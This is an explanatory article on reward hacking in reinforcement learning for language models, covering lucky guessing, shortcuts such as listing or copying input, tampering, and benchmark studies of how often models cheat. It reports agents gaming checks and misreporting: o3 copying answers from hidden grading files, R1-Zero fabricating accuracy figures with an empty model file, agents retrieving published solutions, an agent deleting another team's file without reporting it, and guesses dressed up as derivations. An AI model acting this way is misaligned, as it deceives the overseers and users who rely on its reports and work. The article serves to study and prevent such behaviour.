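# How AI systems earn reward by guessing and repetition, and how to design tasks that prevent it

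## What does it mean to earn reward without solving the task?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a number, and training then adjusts the system so that high-scoring attempts become more common. Researchers long used the method mainly for games and machine control. Since late 2024, AI companies have also relied on it heavily to make large language models better at mathematics, programming and science.

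A scorer measures only part of what a system did, so the system can earn a good score without doing the task. It can guess an answer that happens to be right, repeat an action that is rewarded every time, or follow some other rule that scores well. Training then strengthens whichever behavior earned the reward, just as it would have strengthened a real solution.

### Policy, reward, return and rollout

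*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces the basic vocabulary with a thermostat that has to learn to keep a room at 70°F. At each moment, the thermostat can switch the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. It chooses using a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in every situation. At first these probabilities are arbitrary and the temperature swings wildly. Over many attempts, training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward, and the thermostat learns a rule close to "on below 70, off otherwise" without anyone programming it in.

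A rollout is one complete attempt, and its return is the sum of the rewards collected during it. Designers often give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. Training aims to raise the expected return, which is the average return over all the rollouts the policy might produce.

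For a language model, the policy is the model itself and the situation is the prompt. Designers usually treat the whole response as one action with one reward at the end, so reward and return are the same number. The verifier is the program, model or person that decides the reward.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) as the usual algorithm at present for updating a model from rewards. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem. GRPO calculates each response's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average reward from that response's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation. For example, suppose four of 16 responses have the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each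 wrong one about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the model to make the text of the right responses more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable.

Every word of a response gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the decisive step or an irrelevant aside. If one of the four right answers was a guess, it also gets an advantage of +1.73. If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

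### Why the final answer is usually all that counts

*Tulu 3* (2024), which describes how a family of open language models was trained, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR). Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks the result.

In one of Lambert's examples, the model has to find the sum of all prime numbers below 20. The response lists the eight primes, adds them up and puts 77 in a box. A short program extracts the boxed answer, "regardless of how the model arrived at it", and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77. A response containing only a boxed 77 would earn the same reward. For programming tasks, the verifier runs tests. In another of Lambert's examples, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number,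 and the tests check that it returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1 and 55 for n = 10. A function that only stored those three values would pass.

*Self-Evolution Reasoner* defines the reward as r = 1 if ŷ = y*, and 0 otherwise, where ŷ is the model's final answer and y* is the reference answer. The formula does not include the model's reasoning, which is also part of the response.

This is a deliberate choice, made for good reasons. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the prescribed format. The researchers did not constrain the content of the reasoning because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also avoided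 using neural networks to grade answers or steps in reasoning tasks, because in their experience such graders are prone to reward hacking in large training runs, and retraining them takes a great deal of computation. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*VeriGate* (2026) describes the same trade-off between an outcome check that is hard to fool but doesn't show which steps helped, and a learned grader of steps that gives more information but can be biased or hacked. Most developers have so far preferred the outcome check. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) notes that recent RLVR studies "almost exclusively reward the final answer", and cites a 2022 comparison by Uesato and colleagues in which outcome-only training needed fewer labels but often produced flaky reasoning.

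### Earned and unearned reward

If the verifier checks only the result, the chance that an attempt earns reward has two parts:

P(reward) = P(reward and solved) + P(reward and not solved)

Guessing, repetition and every other shortcut belong to the second term, the unearned part. Training raises the sum.

Suppose a policy takes an exam of 100 questions with four options each. It can solve 40 of them and picks an option at random on the other 60. On average, it will guess 15 of those 60 correctly and score 55, so 27% of its score is unearned. Because of luck, the score will usually fall somewhere between 48 and 62, even though the policy's ability stays the same.

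The unearned share depends heavily on how many questions the policy can solve. If it solves a fraction s of the questions and guesses the rest with a chance g of being right, the share is (1 − s)g / (s + (1 − s)g). With g = 0.25, a policy that solves 80 of the 100 questions gets about 6% of its score from guessing, while one that solves only 10 gets about 69%. Guessing therefore matters most on tasks that are hard for the model, which are also the tasks where developers hope it will learn something new.

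*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) builds a theory of training on this split. It defines the "hacked share" as the second term divided by the total, and points out that the quantity RLVR maximizes depends only on the total. The paper defines a "hack" as an incorrect response that the verifier accepts, so a lucky answer that matches a complete answer key would count as correct. The algebra still holds if "correct" is replaced with "solved". The paper also assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. Real verifiers sometimes do, so the reward can understate what the policy can do as well as overstate it.

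Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits of a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier ones wrong, so copying the hint earned full reward. The model began with a mixture of correct, copied and rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

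They also prove that an observer cannot in general detect the problem from a complete record of prompts, responses, rewards and gradients, because the record would look the same if every accepted response were correct. The proof assumes that the observer has no information about correctness beyond the verifier's decisions, which is not true of a person who knows the task and reads the responses.

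People who build training tasks treat it as a basic requirement that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved", as one of them put it. The quote comes from one of 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers whose views Barber and Denain gathered for the research group Epoch AI. On hard questions, current models often earn reward without solving the task. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) classed between 8.2% and 44.1% of the credited answers from leading models as products of guessing, search or similar shortcuts.

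What counts as solving a task depends on what its designer wanted to test. Ren and colleagues accept testing candidate values as a solution when trial is a recognized method for the problem and the check is conclusive. They reject it when the problem calls for a derivation and the model stops at the first candidate that fits. The same technique can thus count as solving one task but not another. A designer who has not decided what to test cannot say how much of the reward was earned without solving the task.

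### The formal definition of reward hacking

The best-known formal treatment is narrower. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, distinguish a true reward, which measures what the designer wants, from a proxy reward, which is what the system is actually trained on. Write J_true(π) and J_proxy(π) for the expected returns of a policy π under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

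J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, a proxy is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner cares equally about all three. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom equally and ignores the kitchen is also incomplete, but it is not hackable because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

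That second case depends on the robot choosing its rooms without randomness. Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies may choose at random, with any probabilities, two rewards are free of conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant, which rules out almost all pairs. They concede that the definition is strict and that a hackable proxy does not guarantee hacking.

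A lucky guess does not fit this definition well. In the examination, the proxy is the number of answers marked right, and the true reward is the number of questions solved. A policy that leaves its 60 unsolved questions blank scores 40 on both. If it starts to guess, the proxy rises to 55 and the true reward stays at 40. The definition explicitly does not count a change as hacking when one reward rises and the other stays the same. Unearned reward is therefore a broader category than reward hacking as Skalse and colleagues define it.

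Guessing can still cause harm that the definition covers. Suppose training shifts the policy from working to guessing, so that it solves 30 questions and guesses on the other 70. It now scores 47.5 on average, more than the 40 scored by the policy that left blanks, even though it solves fewer questions. And if the designer considers a confident wrong answer worse than a blank, the 45 wrong guesses in the original example already lower the true reward.

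Many authors use "reward hacking" more loosely, for any high reward earned without doing what the designer wanted. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) counts guessed answers and fabricated reasoning under RLVR as examples. The looser sense is more useful here.

### Luck, shortcuts and tampering

A policy can earn reward without solving the task in three ways, which people often confuse. The first is luck, where the policy guesses a correct answer it had no way to determine. The second is a shortcut, a rule that works on the test but fails on the task the test is meant to represent. The third is tampering, where the policy alters the scorer or the signal the scorer sends.

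The Fibonacci problem shows the difference between a shortcut and tampering. A function that stores the three tested values and returns them is a shortcut, because it passes every time but gives nothing useful for n = 11. A policy that edits the test file so that every function passes is tampering. A lucky guess is unlikely to earn reward on this problem, but much more likely to on the four-option examination.

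Changing the conditions often shows whether a model earned reward by luck, by a shortcut, or by controlling the scorer. If the same four-option question is asked again with the options reshuffled, a random guesser will miss it three times in four. A shortcut keeps working when the question is repeated but fails when the test changes. The model that copied its hint, for example, would have failed at once under a verifier that checked all the digits. A policy that controls the scorer can collect reward even on a problem that has no solution. These cases need different remedies. A larger set of possible answers makes lucky guesses much rarer but doesn't stop a model from editing the test file.

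The borders between guessing, shortcuts and tampering are not sharp. If the examination's author made option C correct 40% of the time, a policy that always picks C on its 60 unsolved questions gets 24 right, instead of the 15 expected from random guessing. The extra nine come from a shortcut, although each answer looks like a guess. Skalse and colleagues make a similar point about tampering, which some authors set apart from other reward hacking. They call this distinction "somewhat imprecise" because a reward function could in principle penalize any interference with the scorer, as long as the description of the situation records it. The distinction is still useful in practice, because tampering calls for protection of the scorer, while guessing and shortcuts call for a better task. Repetition is usually a shortcut. For example, the boat in a well-known racing game circled to collect bonus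 items instead of following the course, but it left the scoring system untouched.

A model can earn reward this way without any intention to deceive, because training makes whatever preceded a reward more likely. A policy can answer "C" to every question without representing an examiner, just as the boat could circle without representing a race. Some language models do produce text that conceals what they have done, but a high rate of guessing is not evidence of that. Even without intent, a guessed answer presented after an invented derivation can mislead a reader.

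## Which shortcuts do policies find?

Every shortcut depends on something the scorer doesn't check. A program that counts matching words, for example, may ignore how many words the policy offered. Identifying the missing check usually suggests how to fix it. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) took this approach to benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a command line to carry out tasks in many steps. They derived eight recurring flaws from past incidents and turned them into a checklist for benchmark designers.

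Policies can earn reward by guessing when the scorer doesn't check whether they had grounds for their answers, as with many of the credited answers that Ren and colleagues examined. They can also earn it by repetition when the scorer rewards the same event every time it happens, as it did for the circling boat.

### Returning the input unchanged

Some tasks ask a model to improve a text, but the scorer measures the quality of the result without comparing it to the original. In search-query rewriting, for example, the model rewords a user's query, and the reward depends on the documents that a search engine then finds. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a reward called NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant documents come first among the top ten results. When they reproduced two earlier training methods, the models tended to settle on returning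 the user's query word for word.

This happened because an average rewrite earned less than a copy of the original query. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from more than one document, the original queries scored 0.663. Rewrites by Qwen3-4B, the small language model that the researchers went on to train, scored 0.637 before training, and rewrites by the larger Qwen3-8B scored only 0.430. The researchers suggest that many search models have already seen these benchmarks in training, which makes them so sensitive to wording that even a sensible change can lower the score. One of the earlier methods also told the model to keep the query if it couldn't find a better one.

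With that cautious instruction, the SAGE model changed only 51% of the queries and scored 0.671. A prompt that encouraged it to explore alternatives raised the share to 95% and the score to 0.694. When the researchers also subtracted 0.02 from the reward for every exact copy, the model changed 99.8% of the queries, but the score fell to 0.692. The new prompt therefore accounted for nearly all of the increase in changed queries, and the penalty may have slightly lowered the score by forcing changes to queries that could not be improved.

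Copying the input can be the right answer. *CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) allows for this in a query rewriter built at TikTok for video search. The system samples 30 rewrites of each query and scores them alongside the original. If the original beats all 30 by a set margin, training teaches the model to prefer it. This is more precise than a flat penalty on copying, but it requires the designer to score the input as well as the output.

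### Giving several answers at once

A scorer that gives credit for matches and doesn't penalize extra attempts rewards a policy for listing many answers. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered this in *AffectGPT-RL*, when they trained a model to watch a short video and name the person's emotions, with no fixed list to choose from. Their scorer grouped words of similar meaning and compared the groups with labels people had chosen. Synonyms didn't change the score, but each word with a new meaning was another chance to match a label, and the model began to produce long lists of emotions.

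Listing more words quickly raises the chance of a match. If each word had a 20% chance of matching, independently of the others, a list of five would contain at least one match 67% of the time. The policy can earn this reward without getting better at reading the person's face or voice.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward by a factor below 1 when the model gives more words than there are true labels. Suppose there are two true labels and the model lists eight words. The strictest penalty divides the reward by one more than the number of extra words, which leaves a seventh of it. The second multiplies the reward by the ratio of true labels to words given, here a quarter. The third uses the ratio of the logarithms of those two numbers and leaves a third. (By the same formula, a single extra word would cost the whole reward if there were only one true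 label.)

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists. The benchmark score was 68.4 without a penalty and between 67.6 and 68.1 with one, so the lists had added less than one point. The strictest penalty also made the reward deteriorate, and the researchers recommend the other two. A model that is supposed to state a general rule can also resort to listing, by naming the label of each individual case instead.

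Hedging is a less obvious version, in which a policy combines several readings of a request into one answer. The TikTok rewriter did this during a pilot. Its reward was high when the platform's relevance model, which scores how well a video fits a query, gave high scores to videos users had clicked and low scores to those they had passed over. The policy learned to append phrases for several things the user might have meant. Because the relevance model slightly favored videos that shared words with the query, and the clicked videos covered a wider range of intentions than the ignored ones, the extra phrases raised the scores of the clicked videos and left the others almost unchanged.

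A second flaw made this worse. The relevance model received only the first 30 tokens of a rewrite (a token is a word or part of a word), so a rewrite that ended there earned the same reward as one that was cut off. The reward measures kept improving as the rewrites grew longer. The team found the problem only because it also monitored the average length and the share of rewrites that hit the limit, neither of which was part of the reward.

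Wen and colleagues then multiplied the reward by min(25/L, 1)^0.05, where L is the length in tokens, and by 0.98 if the limit had cut the rewrite off. A rewrite that hit the limit lost only about 3% of its reward. They trained two models on the same week of data, one with the penalty and one without. The penalty reduced the share of rewrites that hit the limit from 82% to 38%, and the average length from 27.6 to 22.9 tokens. The average relevance of the clicked videos rose from 0.374 to 0.394, so the model had not needed the hedging to score well. Such a small penalty may have been enough because this method trains on the two best and two worst of 30 rewrites, and a slight difference in reward can change which ones those are.

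### Finding the answer in a file, or skipping the work

An agent that can read files and run programs has more shortcuts to reward than a model that only writes an answer. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek took them. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, making programs faster and reassembling damaged datasets. Every task can be solved honestly, and the instructions don't mention cheating or monitoring. Software records every command the agent runs and every file it opens, then flags exploits using fixed rules. Thaman reviewed 50 flagged runs by hand and agreed with 47 of the flags. A review of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits.

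In one task, the agent has to search a 50-megabyte log for the identifiers of certain requests. An honest solution takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found a file of grading data that the instructions had not mentioned, and copied the identifiers from it in two calls. The answer was correct, so a scorer that checked only the output would have given full credit.

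Another task asks the agent to prepare data, train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero read the program that checked submissions and found that the program looked for a model file but never loaded it. The agent invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file, which passed every check the agent could see. In its written reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Only a recalculation on hidden data exposed the fabrication. Skipped or faked steps made up 31% of the exploits in the benchmark, and answers taken from nearby files made up another 24%.

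The rates varied widely between models, but all 13 models had higher rates on harder versions of the tasks. The harder versions offered the same shortcuts but took more work to solve honestly, typically 23 tool calls instead of 12. The table shows eight of the 13 models, none of which is current.

| Model | Exploits on standard tasks | Exploits on harder versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
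| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The increases for the two Claude models are too small to be individually significant, but the pattern across all 13 models is clear. It suggests that a low rate on easy tasks is weak evidence about the rate on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models share their initial training, after which V3 learned mainly from example responses and R1-Zero from reward. The gap between them suggests that reinforcement learning is a cause but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in all their later training.

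Thaman also made the environment harder to exploit in four ways. Moving the grader out of the agent's reach and making it reject malformed output reduced the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. Removing unneeded files alone reduced it to 4.1%, verifying each step to 4.4%, and randomizing intermediate results to 5.2%. All four together reduced it to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. With the grading data gone, o3 solved the log task without an exploit. The fixed rules can miss new kinds of exploit, so the true rates may be higher, and Thaman expects hardening to become less effective as models find subtler methods.

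Agents that can change the scorer's files can also tamper with the tests themselves.

### Empty or fixed text that wins over an AI judge

If the verifier is a language model, a response may earn reward without any relevant content. Zheng, Pang and colleagues showed this in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) with a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with responses from a version of GPT-4. The null model achieved a win rate of 86.5% after the benchmark's usual adjustment for length. Its text imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, which caused the judge to misidentify the text it was supposed to compare.

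The researchers had crafted that text deliberately, so it showed that a judge could fail completely but not whether ordinary training would lead a policy to such a response. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which it did. An AI judge compared each response with a reference answer, and the policy ended up writing little more than opening phrases such as "Thought process:", which the judge accepted as correct. In further tests, several judges often accepted a single colon. Training a judge on examples of such openings labeled as wrong made it much more resistant.

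Some agent benchmarks have the same weakness as judges and pass an agent that does nothing. In both cases, the scorer doesn't establish that the response addresses the task.

### How often current agents take shortcuts

Gray Swan, a company that tests the safety of AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its results, on December 1, 2026. The tracker covers 20 models and measures reward hacking as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times.

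Faisal counts a run as a hack if the agent tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 1.1%. Gray Swan reports 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates.

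These percentages leave out unearned reward from lucky guesses. Guessing doesn't involve crossing a boundary or tampering with the scorer, so an agent could guess often and still have a low rate. The rates also depend on the choice of tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects much higher figures from other tests. The evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 attempted to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of MirrorCode, a programming benchmark. The software company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of real programming problems. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

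Online solutions also inflated scores in a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports that 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution or reading the answer from the test's own files. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% of attempts passed honestly, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all attempts. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a widely used set of such tasks.

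Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. Kouremetis found that the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest of three prompts, which listed the forbidden methods and threatened automatic failure. Eight models still passed by cheating, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches toward probing the test system.

Studies disagree partly because they usually rely on people or AI judges to detect shortcuts, and both make mistakes. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in command-line tasks, so that a program can reliably record whether an agent used one. However, the record covers only the planted shortcuts.

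### Shortcuts, missing checks and remedies

| Shortcut | What the scorer does not check | Type of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | Whether the policy had grounds for its answer | More possible answers, or a cost for wrong ones |
| Repeating a rewarded action | Whether it has already paid for the same event | Pay once per event |
| Returning the input | Whether the output improves on the input | Score the input too and compare |
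| Listing many answers | How many answers the policy gave | Limit the number, or reduce the reward for extras |
| Hedging between readings | Whether the answer settles on one reading | Charge for length, and monitor it separately |
| Taking the answer from a file or website | Where the answer came from | Remove access and log what the agent reads |
| Skipping a required step | Whether the agent carried out the step | Recompute intermediate results |
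| Empty or fixed text | Whether the response addresses the task | Test the judge on such text and retrain it |
| Tampering | Whether the scorer is intact | Run the scorer where the agent cannot change it |

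## What does guessing look like in AI solutions, and how common is it?

Guessing is harder to detect than copying an answer from a file, because it leaves no record like the one made when an agent opens a file. A guess also usually comes with several lines of plausible working, so someone has to read the solution and check whether the steps support the answer. Ren and colleagues at Alibaba did this on a large scale in an August 2026 study.

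They call a correct answer reached by an invalid shortcut a "solution hack". A shortcut is invalid if, at an essential step, the model relied on a method that experts would not accept as using the ability the problem should test.

A solution must meet three conditions to count as a hack. The shortcut must replace a step the problem is meant to test, so guessing an incidental value doesn't count. It must also bypass the ability being tested, so an unusual but valid method doesn't qualify. Finally, the reasoning must fail to establish the answer independently, because it shows only that a candidate meets some of the problem's requirements, without ruling out other candidates.

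A hack therefore differs from a flawed positive, which is a correct answer with at least one invalid step. A model can guess without writing anything false, or make a harmless mistake in a genuine derivation. When Ren and colleagues ran a checker for mistaken steps on 226 correct solutions, it passed 15% of the hacks and flagged 53% of the clean solutions.

### Five ways to guess

Ren and colleagues sort hacks into five strategies and a remainder.

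In a numerical search, the model closes in on a value by repeated calculation when the problem calls for a derivation. For example, a model asked to derive the exact sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 and so on might add the first thousand terms, get about 1.644 and notice that this is close to π²/6.

Partial enumeration means trying candidates without showing that the list is complete. Suppose the question is how many positive whole numbers n satisfy 2ⁿ = n². A model that tries 1 to 10 will find 2 and 4 and answer "two". That is correct, but the solution doesn't show that no larger number works.

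Pattern guessing means inferring a general rule from a few cases. In one of the audited solutions, the model had to find a formula for a sequence defined in terms of itself. It listed the terms 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, matched them to multiples of the golden ratio (about 1.618) rounded down, and adopted that as the formula.

In formula guessing, the model asserts a formula instead of deriving it. One problem was to find the longest route that visits all of 1,038 evenly spaced points on a circle and returns to the start. The model stated that the maximum for 2m points "is known to be" 2m² − 2m + 2, checked this for 4, 6 and 8 points, and substituted m = 519. In a physics problem about the shape of a hanging elastic rope, a model got stuck on the tension, recalled that the answer was a parabola, and then added two lines of justification.

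In answer guessing, the model proposes an answer without even using a formula. Asked to identify a salt that is 40.0% metal by mass, a model recalled plausible salts until one matched, instead of using the percentage to work out which salts were possible. Sometimes the guessing is explicit, as in one solution that contains the sentence "I will bet on a small solution I missed", followed by a candidate answer.

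The remainder includes solutions that state a key result without justifying it, or that drop one of the problem's conditions and solve the easier problem. The table shows how the 682 hacks Ren and colleagues sorted were distributed within each subject.

| Strategy | Chemistry | Physics | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | 1.4% | 1.4% | 9.1% |
| Partial enumeration | 4.3% | 0.7% | 7.2% |
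| Pattern guessing | 0.7% | 2.2% | 8.4% |
| Formula guessing | 18.8% | 65.5% | 44.0% |
| Answer guessing | 60.1% | 11.5% | 24.7% |
| Other | 14.5% | 18.7% | 6.7% |

These shares are rough. When an early version of the AI judge and a human expert both considered a solution a hack, they chose the same category only 48% of the time.

In most of these guesses, the model remembers a formula or a compound and uses the data in the problem only to check it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured how much a model can recall in this way. They took a small model trained to produce correct final answers and had it answer competition problems without any reasoning. Depending on the benchmark, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 33% to 73% of the problems. On the American Invitational Mathematics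 Examination (AIME), where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random picks would include the right one about 6% of the time.

The figure was 83% for problems where the model's written solution jumped to the right answer with no valid derivation, which Mang and colleagues call a "miracle step", and 63% for problems with other kinds of faulty reasoning. They suspect that the model had seen many of the answers during its initial training, but they can't separate memory from a good sense of what such answers look like.

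### When guess-and-check is a legitimate method

Mathematicians also guess. In *Untying The Gordian Knot via Experimental Mathematics*, Yao and Zeilberger (2018) advise their colleagues to let a computer generate data and guess the answer before spending days trying to understand a problem, because a short, rigorous proof of the guess often follows. *The Method(!) of "Guess and Check"* (2015) describes one way to complete such a proof, which is to show that the guessed expression satisfies an equation with only one solution. On this view, a guess that passes a conclusive check is a solution, regardless of how it was found.

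Ren and colleagues also accept candidate testing when the check is conclusive. But their main example of a hack in mathematics seems acceptable by that standard. The problem gives a 32-digit number N and asks for six consecutive primes whose product is N. The model took the sixth root of N, which is about 200,162, tested the odd numbers between 200,130 and 200,200 for primality, and multiplied sets of six primes until one product equaled N.

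That check is enough to prove the answer, because every whole number above 1 has only one prime factorization, apart from the order, so no other six primes can have the same product. The same method works for smaller numbers. If three consecutive primes multiply to 1,001, they should be near its cube root, which is about 10. Multiplying 7 × 11 × 13 gives 1,001, so no further derivation is needed.

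Ren and colleagues object that the model verified only that its candidate matched the given product. But the problem asks for nothing more, and no other candidates remain to be excluded, so the solution does establish its answer independently. It could count as a hack only because the problem was supposed to test some other skill. Ren and colleagues mention an intended number-theoretic derivation but don't set it out. A designer who wants that derivation needs a problem that a short search can't solve.

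Their chemistry example is more convincing. A problem asked for the identity of a thallium salt that is 81% thallium by mass. The model recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that it is 81% thallium, and stopped. It never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). Ruling out those two would still not have been enough, because thallium hydrogen phosphate is also 81% thallium. The model's check showed that sulfate fits the percentage, but did not rule out other salts.

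The golden-ratio guess has the same weakness. Multiplying n by 1.618… and rounding down gives the same first twelve terms as multiplying n by 1.6 and rounding down. The thirteenth term is 21 under the first rule and 20 under the second, so a check of ten terms can't distinguish them. The guess lacks a proof. *The art of algorithmic guessing in gfun* (2022) gives a rule that a program guessed from 51 terms of a sequence, warns that the rule is certain only for those terms until someone proves it for the rest, and then provides a proof.

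Using an unintended method and giving an unsupported answer are separate faults. AI solutions to problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, include examples of both. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone called AI solutions to two of his problems valid, although the solutions used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another contributor thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it.

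Solution hacking, as Ren and colleagues define it, can include both, but the objection probably affects only a small part of their count. Numerical search and enumeration, where a conclusive check is most likely, account for about 11% of the 682 hacks they sorted. Some guessed answers and formulas may also have had conclusive checks, but most of the examples in the paper look more like the thallium salt than the six primes.

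### How often models guess

The main part of the study covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models. The problems come from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions written to be very hard for AI systems, and from competition-level sets in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and didn't mention shortcuts.

To calibrate the measurement, 21 experts with PhDs labeled 300 solutions by three of the models as hacked or clean. Each solution had a single expert, who labeled it and later reviewed the label. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labels to refine the instructions for a panel of three AI judges (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and the other 120 for a final test. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. A solution counted as a hack if two of the three judges voted that it was. No model judged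 its own work, so when one of the judges had written the solution, the other two had to agree.

The panel flagged 2.2% of a separate set of 603 solutions to textbook problems, compared with 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. The rate rose with difficulty in all three subjects. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, even though the formal definition covers only correct ones. The share of correct answers that were hacked is more relevant to the reliability of a benchmark score. The table gives that share and each model's "derived accuracy", the percentage of problems it answered correctly without hacking.

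| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers that were hacked | Derived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.7% | 23.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 45.6% | 17.8% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 21.2% | 33.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4% | 19.5% | 30.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
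| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 19.0% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.5% | 28.8% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

Guessing is common enough to change the ranking. GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy, but Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have higher derived accuracy. Gemini has the lowest hack rate, 8.2%, but this figure should be treated with some caution. Because Gemini was one of the three judges, only the other two judged its solutions, and both had to agree to flag one. This is stricter than requiring two votes out of three. Among the models judged by all three, Kimi K3 has the lowest rate, 11.0%.

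In Ren and colleagues' table, the rise in the share of hacked answers comes mainly from the two weakest models, although they describe the share as rising steeply as models get weaker. Ability is more clearly linked to what a model does when it can't solve a problem cleanly. In those cases, GPT-4.1 resorted to a hack 64% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 24%. Weak models gain little from this, since only about 7% of GPT-4.1's hacks ended in a correct answer. But Claude Opus 4.7's hacked solutions were correct slightly more often than its clean ones. A capable model can therefore guess well enough to earn reward if training rewards only final answers.

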